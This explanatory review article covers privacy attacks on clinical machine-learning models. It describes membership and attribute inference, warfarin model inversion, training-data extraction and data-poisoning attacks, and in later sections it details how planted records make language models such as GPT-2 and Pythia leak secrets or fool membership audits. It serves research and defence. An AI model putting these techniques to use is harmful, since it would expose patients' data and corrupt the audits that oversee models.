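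The weights in LORIS are averages from many training runs, a common way to make a model more stable. Each run uses a slightly different selection of patients, so the weights vary randomly between runs. Averaging removes much of this variation, which makes each cohort's influence easier to detect. In these tests, averaging made the models less private without making them noticeably more accurate.

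The attacker in this study had a great deal of help: they held the complete records of all six cohorts, knew the type of model and roughly how the developers had trained it, and only had to choose among known cohorts. The developers of LORIS had already published which cohort they used, so the attack on the real model only confirmed public information and did not identify any individual. But a cohort can correspond to one hospital or one rare cancer, and someone who knows that a relative took part in a study could learn from the attack that a company had used the study's data.

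### AI agents as auditors

Few hospitals have staff who could run such tests. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, July 2026) examined whether AI agents could run them instead. The agents received a clinical model, patient data and pseudocode for four attacks, including membership inference with four shadow models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each completed all 18 of their audits correctly, and the older GPT-4o completed 11 of 18. The 54 runs cost about $47 in total.

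The six audited models predicted breast cancer or death in intensive care. In the reference results, the membership attack was right at most about 52 percent of the time, so every model received a nearly perfect score for resisting it. These scores are weaker evidence of privacy than they seem. The audit queried at most 200 members and 200 non-members, so chance alone could easily change the accuracy by a few points. It also measured only average accuracy. An attack that identified five of the 200 members with certainty and guessed about everyone else would be right 50.6 percent of the time, and the model would still score 0.99 out of 1.

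Eniolade acknowledges that this kind of audit may underestimate the leak. The agents' success shows that a hospital can now cheaply run a test written as pseudocode, but an attacker with the same pseudocode could too.

### Why do the results differ so much?

Overfitting explains part of the difference. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that the success of the likelihood-ratio attack is strongly related to the ratio of a model's test loss to its training loss. Developers can calculate this ratio without running an attack. For Llemr it was about 1.13, which fits the weak result. But the ratio is also an average, and could be low even if the model had memorised a few unusual patients' records.

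Model size is a less reliable guide. Nemecek and colleagues cite earlier research in which larger clinical language models leaked more than smaller ones, with leakage of up to 7 percent. Yet in the cohort study, a logistic regression with 22 parameters leaked more than a neural network with 818. The amount of data probably matters more, because one patient among 964 influences a model much more than one among tens of thousands. The effect of a whole cohort is also easier to see, because 35 patients with similar characteristics push the weights in similar directions.

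Rare patients are more exposed than others because, as in the dosing example, the model has to change more to fit them. They are also easier to recognise, since few other people could match the record. A test on randomly chosen patients will include few of them, so its average will hide how exposed they are.

Finally, the risk depends heavily on what the attacker already has. In most of these tests, the attacker had complete records. Wang and colleagues gave their attacker full access to the parameters of the diabetes readmission model, but only a patient's race, age and gender. The attacker filled in the missing characteristics with whatever values gave the lowest loss, and checked whether the result looked like a real patient. The reconstruction was more likely to be realistic if the model had been trained on someone with those characteristics. The attack's AUROC was between 0.58 and 0.65,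 depending on how the attacker judged realism.

This is higher than for Llemr, but the attack detects only whether anyone with that combination of characteristics was in the training data. In a town with several women of the neighbour's age and race, a correct answer might refer to any of them. The attack would mainly threaten people whose combination is unique in the area.

All of these attackers also left the training data unchanged. Someone who can add poisoned records may be able to strengthen a membership test or make its results worthless.

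### The limit that differential privacy sets

The attacks described so far can show that a model leaks, but a failed attack cannot show that it doesn't. Differential privacy is a guarantee about every possible attack. A training method A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible trained models. The probabilities come from random noise that the method adds during training. The smaller ε and δ are, the less difference one person's record can make.

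The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let S be all the models that would lead the attacker to call a certain person a member. If the person's record is in D but not in D′, the probability on the left is the attacker's true-positive rate and the one on the right is the false-positive rate. Therefore

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε · false-positive rate + δ.

With ε = 1, a negligible δ and a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, the true-positive rate is at most 0.27 percent. Among the 100,000 candidates, the attacker would make fewer than three true accusations for every 99 false ones. This limit holds however much computing power the attacker has, even if they know every other record in the dataset. The attack in the original example, with its true-positive rate of 10 percent, requires an ε of at least 4.6. With ε = 10, e^ε is about 22,000, and the formula allows any true-positive rate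 at this false-positive rate.

Yeom and colleagues proved a simpler limit, that the attacker's advantage is at most e^ε − 1 when δ is zero. This is about 10.5 percentage points when ε is 0.1, but once ε exceeds about 0.69 the limit is above 100 points and therefore uninformative.

The guarantee covers one record at a time. Covering 35 patients means applying the inequality 35 times in a row, which replaces ε with 35ε. Even with ε = 1, that gives no useful protection against someone trying to detect the smallest cancer cohort. The guarantee weakens in the same way for a patient who appears in ten rows because of ten hospital visits, unless the developers treat all ten as one record when they add the noise.

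### What private training costs

The usual method for neural networks is to add noise at every step of training. The developers calculate a gradient gᵢ for each of the B patients in a batch, which shows how that patient's record would change the weights. They shrink any gradient longer than a limit C to that length, add up the results, and add random noise:

g = (1/B) · (Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise)

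The noise has a standard deviation of σC, and a larger σ gives more privacy. The limit C restricts each patient's influence, and the noise hides what remains.

Both parts of the method affect unusual patients most, so the model's privacy comes partly from learning less from them. For the patient with x = 4 whose dose the line 20 + 10x misses by 30 mg, the gradient for the weight on x is 2 · 30 · 4 = 240. For a patient with x = 1 whose dose the line misses by 0.1 mg, it is 0.2. If C is 1 and this is the only weight, clipping reduces the first gradient to 1 and leaves the second unchanged. The clipped gradients of 35 similar patients add up to at most 35, and the noise is equally strong whatever the group's size, so it obscures a small group's contribution more.

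Pareja Monturiol and colleagues measured how much adding noise lowers the performance of logistic regression, using a library that adds it differently. The next table shows the attack's accuracy for all six cohorts and the model's AUROC for the largest and smallest. A model with an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Privacy setting | Attack using probabilities | Attack using parameters | Model's AUROC, 964 patients | Model's AUROC, 35 patients |
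|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 93% | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| ε = 100 | 86% | 87% | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| ε = 10 | 78% | 64% | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| ε = 1 | 58% | 52% | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| ε = 0.1 | 54% | 51% | 0.51 | 0.50 |

Settings with a strong privacy guarantee made the model almost useless. The researchers consider an ε of about 10 the best compromise. At that level, the formal limit allows nearly any attack, but the noise still made the attacks they tried noticeably less accurate.

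They also state that, unlike earlier studies, they did not see the noise harm some groups more than others, but their results suggest that it harmed the smallest cohort more. At ε = 10, that cohort's AUROC fell by 0.08, while those of the other five fell by 0.02 at most. With the neural network, the smallest cohort lost 0.15 and the others between 0.01 and 0.10, compared with the same training method without noise. These figures come from patients in the training data, so part of the loss may be in memorisation that would not have helped new patients. Still, a hospital that adopts private training should check its accuracy separately for small groups. AUROC is also a poor measure of harm, which is why Fredrikson and colleagues used a simulated trial to estimate how such noise would affect warfarin patients.

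As an alternative, Pareja Monturiol and colleagues replaced the finished model with an approximation called a tensor train. They built it from the original model's outputs, which the strictest version rounded to yes or no, and then scrambled its parameters so that they reveal no more than its answers do. They describe the protection as comparable to differential privacy. For the neural network, the strictest version did slightly better than noise at ε of about 10. For logistic regression, noise at ε = 10 protected better against an attacker who could see probabilities (78 percent compared with 82) and was more accurate for five of the six cohorts. The tensor train also offers no formal limit on what its answers reveal.

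A hospital could instead withhold the probabilities and show only yes-or-no answers, which requires no retraining. This reduced detection of the 35-patient cohort from 92 to 51 percent for the averaged model, but across all six cohorts the attack was still right 91 percent of the time. Physicians would also be unable to distinguish a patient with a 51 percent chance of responding to treatment from one with a 95 percent chance.

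## Can a recommendation reveal a person's hidden attributes?

In attribute inference, or model inversion, the attacker uses a model to infer a missing attribute in a person's record. With warfarin, the missing attribute is the patient's genotype and the main clue is the dose. A relative who reads the label, or an insurer that pays for the tablets, may know the dose without seeing a genetic test.

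### Running the dosing model backwards

Fredrikson and colleagues imagined an attacker who can use a dosing model and knows one patient's stable dose. The attacker also knows either a few basic facts about the patient (age group, race, height and weight) or everything except the genotype. Finally, the attacker knows how common each characteristic is among patients and how large the model's errors usually are. Researchers often publish both along with the model.

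The attacker tries each possible genotype g in the model and gives it a score:

score(g) = Σ π(y, f(x)) · Π pᵢ(xᵢ)

The sum covers every complete record x that has genotype g and matches the known facts. For each record, f(x) is the recommended dose, y is the dose the patient takes, and π is the probability of needing y when the model recommends f(x). The factors pᵢ are the frequencies of the characteristics. If the attacker doesn't know whether the patient smokes, the sum includes one record for a smoker and one for a non-smoker, each weighted by how common it is. The attacker then picks the genotype with the highest score.

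Suppose the target is the 68-year-old woman who takes 24 mg a week, and the attacker knows everything about her except her variant of *VKORC1*, which could be A/A, A/G or G/G. The model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 mg, so the fit in the table below is exp(−(24 − f)²/200).

| Genotype | Frequency | Recommended dose | Fit to 24 mg | Frequency × fit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
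| A/A | 36% | 25 mg | 0.995 | 0.358 | 62% |
| A/G | 34% | 35 mg | 0.546 | 0.186 | 32% |
| G/G | 30% | 45 mg | 0.110 | 0.033 | 6% |

The attacker guesses A/A, with a 62 percent chance of being right. If the model's errors were half as large, that chance would rise to 92 percent, so a more accurate dosing model also makes the attacker's guess more reliable.

Fredrikson and colleagues argue that no method makes fewer mistakes on average than theirs if the attacker knows only how common each characteristic is separately. Multiplying those frequencies treats the characteristics as unrelated. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, call this a very strong assumption in a later version of the attack. The assumption is certainly wrong for warfarin, because *VKORC1* variants are much more common in some ethnic groups than in others. An attacker who knows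 a patient's race could guess the variant more accurately than from the general frequencies, without any dosing model.

### How often the attack was right

Fredrikson and colleagues tested the attack on the warfarin consortium's data, after removing patients whose genotypes were missing. They trained the dosing model on 2,644 patients and kept 853 for validation. For comparison, they built an "ideal" predictor, a logistic regression trained on the consortium's records to predict genotype directly.

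Always guessing the most common *VKORC1* genotype would be right for 36 percent of patients. The attack was right for up to 58 percent. The ideal predictor was right for about 5 percentage points more, but the attack did slightly better on rare genotypes.

The attack failed for *CYP2C9*. About 75 percent of patients share one genotype, and neither the attack nor the ideal predictor was more accurate than always guessing that genotype.

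The attack was also a little more accurate for patients in the model's training data, by 3 percentage points for *VKORC1* and 1.5 for *CYP2C9*. (The paper's introduction gives 4 percent for accuracy, but in the detailed results 4 points is the difference in AUROC.) The gap was probably not chance, because one persisted on average when the researchers divided the patients in 100 other ways.

### Privacy noise in a simulated trial

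The researchers then tried to stop the attack with differential privacy, using two methods published in 2012. One adds noise to the function that the regression minimises. The other produces a noisy artificial dataset, and anyone can then fit an ordinary regression to it.

With the noisy regression at ε = 1, the attack on *VKORC1* was only about 5 points better than guessing, and patients in the training data were no more exposed than anyone else. This protection soon disappeared as ε rose, and at ε = 20 the attack did nearly as well as it had against the ordinary model. At every ε tested, the artificial datasets revealed more about *VKORC1* than the noisy regression did, so two methods with the same ε can differ in how well they protect a patient's genotype.

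Noise also makes the doses less accurate, but the size of the error doesn't show how much harm it does, because clinicians correct a bad starting dose as INR results come in. Fredrikson and colleagues therefore simulated a 90-day clinical trial with patients drawn from the validation group. Each patient started treatment in three ways:

- a fixed dose of 10 mg a day for two days, the standard practice
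- twice the daily dose recommended by the ordinary genetic model, for two days
- twice the daily dose recommended by a model with privacy noise, for two days

After that, the simulation adjusted each dose by the rules of a real warfarin trial. For the rest of the first week, it also scaled the doses in the two genetic groups by the model's original prediction, so the harm from a bad prediction continued for several more days. A mathematical model of how the body absorbs and responds to warfarin predicted each patient's INR, and the researchers used published figures to convert the INR values into risks of stroke, bleeding and death.

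When ε was 5 or less, the noisy models increased the risks of stroke and death compared with the fixed dose, with the risk of death up to 1.26 times as high. The risk of bleeding also rose with the noisy regression, but with the artificial datasets the increase was significant only when ε was 1 or less. When ε was 20 or more, the noisy models seemed to reduce some risks but offered little privacy. None of the ε values tested gave patients both privacy and safe doses.

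A relative risk of 1.26 can mean a small absolute increase in deaths. If 1 percent of patients on the fixed dose died, 1.26 percent would die under the noisy model. The result also depends on two early methods and a small dataset. With more patients, the same ε would require less noise relative to the data. But the fixed dose reveals nothing about anyone's genes, so a clinic that wanted the privacy of ε = 1 would have done better to use the fixed dose than the genetic model.

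### Is this a leak?

Shokri and colleagues argue in *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* that the warfarin attack does not necessarily breach anyone's privacy. They draw on "Statistical inference considered harmful", a 2016 blog post by Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy. *VKORC1* affects the dose that every patient needs, including those who never gave their records to the consortium. Anyone who knows this can infer something about a patient's genes from the dose. Leaving that patient's record out would not prevent the inference, and a model without the correlation would be useless for dosing.

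Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, make the same argument about US census data. Medical research has shown that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who learns that a man smokes can conclude that he has a higher risk. That research did not violate his privacy, and it may have ended before he was born. They write that calling it a violation is "to define science to be a privacy attack".

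The warfarin results mostly support this objection. The attack beat guessing by 22 points for patients in the training data and by about 19 points for patients outside it. Only the 3-point difference is evidence of a leak about the people in the dataset. Shokri and colleagues add that an attacker couldn't tell which guesses were more accurate without already knowing who was in the training data. The correlation was also publicly known, as researchers had published more than 50 papers on predicting warfarin doses from genes and other characteristics by early 2013.

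The best reply is that the smoking example relies on a fact everybody already knows. Jayaraman and Evans, following the computer scientist Graham Cormode, argue that a privacy risk exists whenever a model lets someone make a more accurate guess about a person, whether or not that person's record was in the training data. Suppose a company discovers that the right dose of its new drug depends on a gene that also raises the risk of dementia. If it publishes a dosing calculator, an employer who sees an employee's prescription could infer that employee's risk of dementia, which nobody outside the company could have done before.

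Both arguments can be right because they concern different harms, which need different remedies. A patient who refuses to contribute a record avoids the extra exposure of being in the training data, but the employer can still use the calculator. Preventing that would require the company to restrict access to the calculator or the patient to keep the dose secret. Fredrikson and colleagues suggest strict access controls where privacy and usefulness fundamentally conflict.

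### What does the model add?

Yeom and colleagues later considered two ways to measure what was in dispute. Their main test compares how often an attacker is right about people in the training data with how often the same attacker is right about the general population. For the warfarin attack on *VKORC1*, the difference is about 3 points. The other test compares the attacker with someone who has no model. They rejected it as their main test because it doesn't isolate the risk to people in the training data.

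They found that this risk depends on overfitting and on *influence*, or how much the hidden attribute changes the model's output. If a gene hardly changes the recommended dose, an attacker can learn little about anyone's gene from the dose. If the gene changes the dose enormously, the attacker can infer it for people both in and outside the training data. Being in the training data adds the most risk when the gene's influence is between these extremes.

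Jayaraman and Evans compared the attack with what an attacker could infer from similar data without the model. Such an attacker can use *imputation*, the method statisticians have long used to fill gaps in surveys by predicting missing values from known ones. If imputation works as well as the attack, the attacker has gained nothing from the model.

By this standard, many published attacks did badly. *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?* (Mehnaz, Dibbo and colleagues, 2022) presented one of them, reporting that it significantly outperformed earlier methods and that some groups in the training data could be more exposed than others. Jayaraman and Evans rebuilt the attack from the published description and found that always guessing the most common value was more accurate in three of four tests. When the hidden attribute was the ethnicity of Texas hospital patients, that simple guess was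 right 72 percent of the time, compared with at most 64 percent for attacks that relied mainly on the model's outputs.

As with membership inference, though, an attack that is poor on average can still expose some people. Jayaraman and Evans therefore measured how many of an attacker's 100 most confident guesses were correct. They trained a neural network on 50,000 Texas hospital records to predict which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had. The attacker tried to identify Hispanic patients, who made up about 28 percent of the total. An attacker with white-box access found the ten neurons most closely related to Hispanic ethnicity, then ranked patients by how active those neurons were. The table shows the share of the 100 guesses that were correct.

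| What the attacker can use | 5,000 similar records | 500 similar records | 50 similar records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar records only | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Similar records and the model's outputs | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| Similar records and the model's parameters | 64% | 51% | 50% |

When the attacker had 5,000 similar records, access to the model made no clear difference. With only 50, imputation was no better than picking patients at random, but an attacker who could see the model's parameters was right half the time. That attacker learned from the model how ethnicity was related to the other facts in a hospital record, which 50 records were too few to show.

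The ideal predictor in the warfarin study was close to an imputation attacker with plenty of data, and it did better than model inversion. Model inversion therefore adds nothing for someone who has downloaded the consortium's records, though it could help a great deal in exploiting the hypothetical dementia gene.

The choice of measurement also affects whether differential privacy counts as a defence. Differential privacy limits the gap that Yeom and colleagues measure, because that gap comes from individual records. Jayaraman and Evans found that it did not stop their attack, which uses patterns shared by thousands of records. Fredrikson and colleagues could stop their attack only by adding enough noise to blur the relationship between gene and dose, which probably explains why the simulated patients were harmed.

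### What a model reveals about a hospital or lender

Property inference exposes an institution's secret rather than one person's. Shokri and colleagues describe earlier work in which attackers used a model's parameters to infer whether its training data included people of a particular race. A hospital might not want outsiders to know that it trained a diagnostic model on almost no Black patients, but a regulator or a Black patient would have good reason to find out. An attacker might also estimate what share of a clinic's patients have HIV or an opioid addiction, which could stigmatise a small town even if nobody identified any patients.

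The attacker can use shadow models, as in the attack on the cancer model LORIS, but train some on data in which 2 percent of patients have HIV and others on data in which 10 percent do.

Sometimes an attacker only needs to average the model's predictions. If a lender fits a logistic regression without penalising the constant term, the average predicted risk for the borrowers in the training data equals the share who defaulted. Suppose a competitor submits 1,000 typical applicants and gets an average predicted risk of 9 percent, while its own model gives 4 percent for the same people. If the two lenders have similar customers, the first lender's past loans probably defaulted about twice as often as the competitor's. An investor could profit from knowing this before the lender published its accounts. The estimate would be wrong if the lender had deliberately adjusted its scores or had a very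 different mix of customers in the past.

Differential privacy does little to help here because a default rate depends on thousands of records. The lender would do better to show the loan officer a risk category instead of a precise probability, and to limit how many invented applicants one account can submit.

### Copying out the training data

The attacks described so far produce guesses, and even an attack that appears to recover training data may produce only an average of it. *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) extended model inversion to models that output confidence scores. The attack can produce a recognisable picture of a person from a face recognition model, but Shokri and colleagues point out that the picture is an average of that person's photographs, not a copy of any one. The same method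 would give an average of many patients' genomes if applied to the warfarin model.

A language model can sometimes reproduce a passage from its training data word for word, which researchers call verbatim extraction. An attacker types the beginning of a patient's note and lets the model continue. The chance of getting the original text is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each of its tokens. For a 20-token passage, the chance is about one in a million if each token has a probability of 50 percent. If training has raised each probability to 99 percent, perhaps because the passage appeared many times, the chance is about 82 percent. The attacker must still distinguish real notes from invented ones, since the model can write both equally fluently.

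There is little direct evidence about medical models. Tonekaboni and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that such memorisation had not been studied comprehensively. The closest earlier work they found tried to extract personal identifiers from a language model trained on medical text. Simple methods failed, though more advanced ones might do better. The membership attack on Llemr worked equally well on reworded text, so it also gave no sign that the model had memorised exact wording.

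Tonekaboni and colleagues tested whether training data could be extracted from EHRMamba2, a model that produces medical codes instead of text. They gave it different amounts of information about 3,000 patients in its training data and compared the next 100 codes it produced with the real ones. The match was closer when they supplied more of a patient's history. But the best matches were mostly short records full of routine laboratory tests with normal results, and the model produced rare codes less often than they occurred in the real data.

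They then looked for sensitive diagnoses, after removing any directly related codes from each prompt. They flagged a patient if the diagnosis appeared in more than 30 percent of the futures the model generated.

| Diagnosis | Patients who have it | Flagged from demographics alone | Flagged from 50 codes | Flags from 50 codes that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 4.7% | 0 | 23 | 41% |
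| Substance abuse | 6.7% | 0 | 162 | 58% |
| Mental health condition | 6.0% | 0 | 202 | 72% |

Someone who knows only a patient's age and sex would therefore learn almost nothing from this model. Someone with 50 codes could learn a lot about a few patients, but the model missed at least 88 percent of the patients with each kind of condition.

A correct flag doesn't prove that the model remembered the patient. In one case, it predicted HIV after a test showed a very low count of one type of immune cell, but a physician might have suspected HIV from the same result. In another, the prompt described a 48-year-old with a history of falls and a brief emergency department visit, and the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31 percent of the futures it generated. Tonekaboni and colleagues treat this as a failed test because nothing in the prompt clearly pointed to alcohol. But heavy drinking is a common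 cause of falls, so the prediction could be ordinary statistical inference. If the model predicted alcohol abuse just as often for similar patients it was not trained on, it would probably have learned something about falls rather than about this patient.

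## Can an attacker poison a model to make it leak more?

A hospital in a consortium can usually both supply training records and query the finished model, so it can add false records that make the model reveal more about the other hospitals' patients. An attacker who can only contribute records can damage the model's advice but learns nothing about other people's records, and one who can only query the model is limited to what it already leaks.

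Suppose such a hospital wants to know whether a partner contributed the record of a patient with x = 4 who takes 60 mg a week. The other five training records lie on the dosing line 20 + 10x. Hers does too, so the model recommends 60 mg for her with or without her record, and the hospital cannot tell from any query whether she is in the data. The hospital then adds a false copy of her record with a dose of 0 mg. The recommendation for x = 4 falls to 37.5 mg if her real record is absent but only to 43.6 mg if it is present, so the hospital can now tell whether she is in the data.

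Adding correct copies would not help the attacker, since the model would recommend 60 mg whether or not her real record was in the training data. The false copy moves the recommendation away from her true dose, so including her real record would move it back toward that dose.

This attack always works against some models. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each patient the majority label of the most similar records, say the closest three. The attacker adds a correct copy of the patient's record, a mislabelled copy, and a mislabelled record that is almost identical. If the real record is in the data, the three exact matches vote two to one for the true label. If not, the near-copy becomes the third-closest record, and the majority label is false. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) proves that this works even for patients whose presence in the data nobody could detect without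 poisoning.

### Mislabelled copies of one record

Neural networks vary from one training run to the next, so the attacker needs a larger gap. Tramèr and colleagues tested how large a gap they could create in networks that classify small photographs. They picked 250 photographs at random from a collection of 50,000 and added 1 to 16 copies of each, all with the same wrong label. They trained 128 networks, each on a random half of the collection plus the false copies. They then ran the likelihood-ratio attack on each network, using the others as shadow models.

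With eight false copies, the attack identified 59 percent of members, up from 7 percent, at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. A single copy increased the share identified by a factor of 1.75. To find half the members, an attacker would have wrongly accused 24 percent of non-members without poisoning and 0.05 percent with it. If a neighbour had a 1 percent chance of being in the data, a positive result would raise that to about 41 percent with the ordinary attack and about 86 percent with the poisoned one.

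Eight images are about 0.03 percent of the training data, but the researchers attacked all 250 photographs at once, which took up to 4,000 false images. The model's accuracy fell from 92 to 88 percent. An attacker targeting one patient would need far fewer false records and would probably leave accuracy almost unchanged.

One photograph of a ship shows why the attack works. Without poisoning, the networks gave the correct label a probability of at least 99.98 percent whether or not they had trained on the photograph. With 16 mislabeled copies in the training data, networks that had not trained on the original gave the correct label a probability of at most 2.4 percent, while those that had gave it between 0.4 and 28.5 percent. Any probability above 2.4 percent revealed that the original was in the data. The copies all need the same wrong label. When the researchers gave each copy a different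 one, the attack did worse than with no poisoning.

Poisoning mainly harms people whom membership inference would otherwise miss. Adding four false copies raised the true-positive rate from 0.1 to 43 percent for the 5 percent of photographs hardest to detect. The rate for the easiest 5 percent was already 73 percent and hardly changed. A patient with textbook symptoms is normally safer than one with a rare disease, but an attacker who can add records can remove that protection.

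Poisoning also reduces the computation the attack needs. With 16 false copies, using a single threshold for every target worked nearly as well as using 128 shadow models. The attacker still needs to know most of the target's record, though a similar photograph of the same object was often enough. Tramèr and colleagues did not try to hide the false copies, so they measured what an attacker could achieve if nobody inspected the data.

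### Hidden attributes and secret numbers

The same method can strengthen attribute inference. Tramèr and colleagues trained a model on census records to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, and tried to infer each target's gender. They added false copies of each target's record, some listing the target as male and others as female, all with the wrong income label. With 16 copies, the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent rose from 1 to 30 percent.

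This partly answers Jayaraman and Evans's objection that such attacks achieve no more than imputation. Without poisoning, the attack did worse than imputation at inferring gender, but it did better with four or more false copies. The gain was smaller for marital status, where imputation still did better at false-positive rates above 5 percent.

The researchers also hid six-digit numbers in the training text of small versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The attacker chose the unusual text that came before each number, as someone who designs a hospital form might, and planted 64 more copies of that text followed by zeros. The median number of guesses needed to find the hidden number fell from 9,018 to 230. An attacker who could only plant copies of the preceding text, not choose it, needed about 3.5 times fewer guesses on average than without poisoning. These models were tiny by current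 standards and the training text came from Wikipedia, so we cannot use these results to predict how easily someone could extract a patient's details from a modern clinical model.

### Exposing many patients at once

A dishonest hospital can also poison a model without targeting a particular patient. Tramèr and colleagues simulated two institutions that each supplied half the training data, one of which gave all its images the same label. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, the share of the other institution's records that the attack detected rose from 9 to 16 percent. This is a modest gain for corrupting half the data, and anyone who looked at the labels would notice. But institutions sometimes train a model through secure multiparty computation, a cryptographic method that hides each one's records from the others, so they can't check each other's labels. The dishonest institution follows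 the protocol exactly and cheats only in the data it supplies.

*Amplifying Membership Exposure via Data Poisoning* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks that target everyone with a certain label, such as all patients whose tissue images show cancer. In the simpler version, the attacker labels similar images of cancer as healthy and adds them to the training data. The model can then fit the correctly labeled cancer images only by learning details specific to each one, which makes it easier to detect that they were used in training.

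The other version uses correct labels. The attacker alters an image of healthy tissue too slightly for a person to notice, but the network's feature extractor (the part that turns an image into a list of numbers) represents it much like an image of cancer. The label "healthy" is still true, so a specialist who checks it will find nothing wrong. Both versions require similar images, but this one also requires the attacker to know which feature extractor the developers use. An attacker could plausibly know this because many developers start from a public extractor. The table shows the range of results for five networks on images of lymph-node tissue.

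| Poisoning | Attack's AUROC | Members detected at 1% false positives | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54–0.62 | 0.9–1.4% | 83–89% |
| Wrong labels | 0.62–0.74 | 1.7–2.4% | 77–84% |
| Correct labels, altered images | 0.59–0.67 | 1.1–1.7% | 80–86% |

These gains are small for an attacker who added 5,000 images to 10,000 genuine ones, partly because Chen and colleagues used a simpler membership test than the likelihood-ratio attack for their main results. In a separate test on ordinary photographs, the attack that used altered but correctly labelled images almost stopped working when the developers fine-tuned the feature extractor instead of leaving it fixed. A hospital that retrains the whole network would therefore have some protection from altered images, but not from wrong labels, which remained effective.

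### Counting a partner's patients

An attacker can also use poisoning to find out how common a characteristic is among a partner's patients. Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar (2021), in *Property Inference from Poisoning*, add records that all have the characteristic and all carry the same label. If these records make up a share p of the training data, and a share t of the genuine records have the characteristic, an ideal model will give a person with that characteristic the probability

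(p + t(1 − p) · q) / (p + t(1 − p))

where q is the probability it would have given without poisoning.

Suppose a hospital contributes 5 percent of the records, all of them for patients with HIV and all labelled "readmitted". It then asks the model about a patient with HIV whose real risk of readmission is 20 percent. If 5 percent of the partners' patients have HIV, the model gives a risk of about 61 percent and predicts readmission. If 15 percent have it, the false records carry less weight, and the model gives a risk of about 41 percent and predicts no readmission. The hospital can therefore tell from the yes-or-no answer which of the two shares is correct.

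Chase and colleagues tested this on census records and company emails. With 9 to 10 percent of the data poisoned, the attacker chose correctly between two possible shares more than 90 percent of the time, using only the predicted labels. The attack also worked on a random characteristic unrelated to the model's predictions, for which an earlier attack without poisoning did no better than guessing. But the training sets held only 1,000 or 2,000 records, so 10 percent meant 100 or 200 poisoned records.

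The attack in *SNAP* (Chaudhari, Abascal and colleagues, 2022) needed much less poisoned data because the attacker could see the model's probabilities as well as its labels. With 0.4 percent of the census data poisoned, the attacker could tell with 96 percent accuracy whether a group made up 1 or 3.5 percent of the records. With at most eight false records, the attacker could tell with more than 95 percent accuracy whether a small group was present at all. A hospital could use such a test to learn whether a partner had treated anyone with a certain rare disease, without knowing any patient's record. Neither study used medical data, and both assumed that the attacker knew how the developers trained the model and had similar records to practise on.

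### False accusations and false denials

Poisoning can also make a membership test give the wrong answer. *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) presents PoisonM, an attack that plants text to make a language model look as if it had trained on a document that was not in its data. It can also make a document that was in the data look absent.

Whether a test is wrong depends on what counts as a match. If the training data contains a paraphrase of a patient's note, many people would say the model had trained on the note. Mangaokar and colleagues therefore tried several definitions, including exact matches, shared phrases and similar meanings. To cause a false accusation, the attacker writes text that falls just outside the definition but affects the model much as the real document would. To cause a false denial, the attacker replaces a matching document with another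 that still matches but leaves little sign of the real document in the model.

They fine-tuned Pythia, a family of open language models, on 100,000 ordinary passages and 500 passages from a test collection. The attacker planted ten texts for each false accusation and replaced one text for each false denial. The table gives the AUROC of the strongest test on passages containing personal details, for a model with 6.9 billion parameters. A value below 0.5 means the test tends to rank non-members above members.

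| What counts as a match | Clean data | Poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| The exact text | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| Any shared run of seven tokens | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| A similar meaning | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Few changes to the characters | 0.64 | 0.34 |

The result for exact matches is the least troubling, because the planted text can be almost the same as the document. A court might reasonably decide that the model had trained on it. The result for similar meanings is more serious, because the definition already allows for paraphrases.

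Mangaokar and colleagues also prove that the better a test does on clean data, the more exposed it is to this attack. They add the test's advantage over guessing on clean data to its advantage on poisoned data, each summed over all thresholds, and show that the total cannot exceed the attacker's error in imitating the effect of real documents. If that error is zero and the test has an advantage of 0.3 on clean data, its advantage on poisoned data is at most −0.3. This happens because the attacker exploits the same signal that the test relies on. If the attacker cannot find good imitations, the theorem does not rule out a test that is both accurate and robust. In the experiments, the imitations were usually good enough, and the test that did best on clean personal details did worst after poisoning.

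Poisoning can make audits unreliable. Suppose a patient group accuses a vendor of training on hospital notes without permission, and offers a membership test as evidence. If someone on the accusing side could have added text to the training data, a positive result proves little. This is true even if the p-value is very small, because a p-value measures how often chance would produce the result and doesn't account for tampering. Mangaokar and colleagues found that even a test on a whole collection of documents gave p-values below 0.001 for documents that were not in the training data.

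A negative result is also weak evidence if the vendor or one of its employees could have replaced records. Both attacks could undermine a fairness audit that uses a membership test to check whether a model learned from minority patients. Auditors would do better to examine a saved copy of the training data, with a record of who supplied each item, and use membership tests only to decide where to look. The experiments fine-tuned only a few models, and the attacks may be harder to carry out on pretraining text.

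### Does private training stop these attacks?

Differential privacy limits how much an attack can reveal about one person's record, and this limit holds for any dataset, including one with thousands of false records. But poisoning may bring the actual leak closer to the limit. A hospital that chooses a weak guarantee, such as ε = 10, is relying on ordinary attacks falling well short of the limit. Mislabelled copies of a person's record could close much of that gap.

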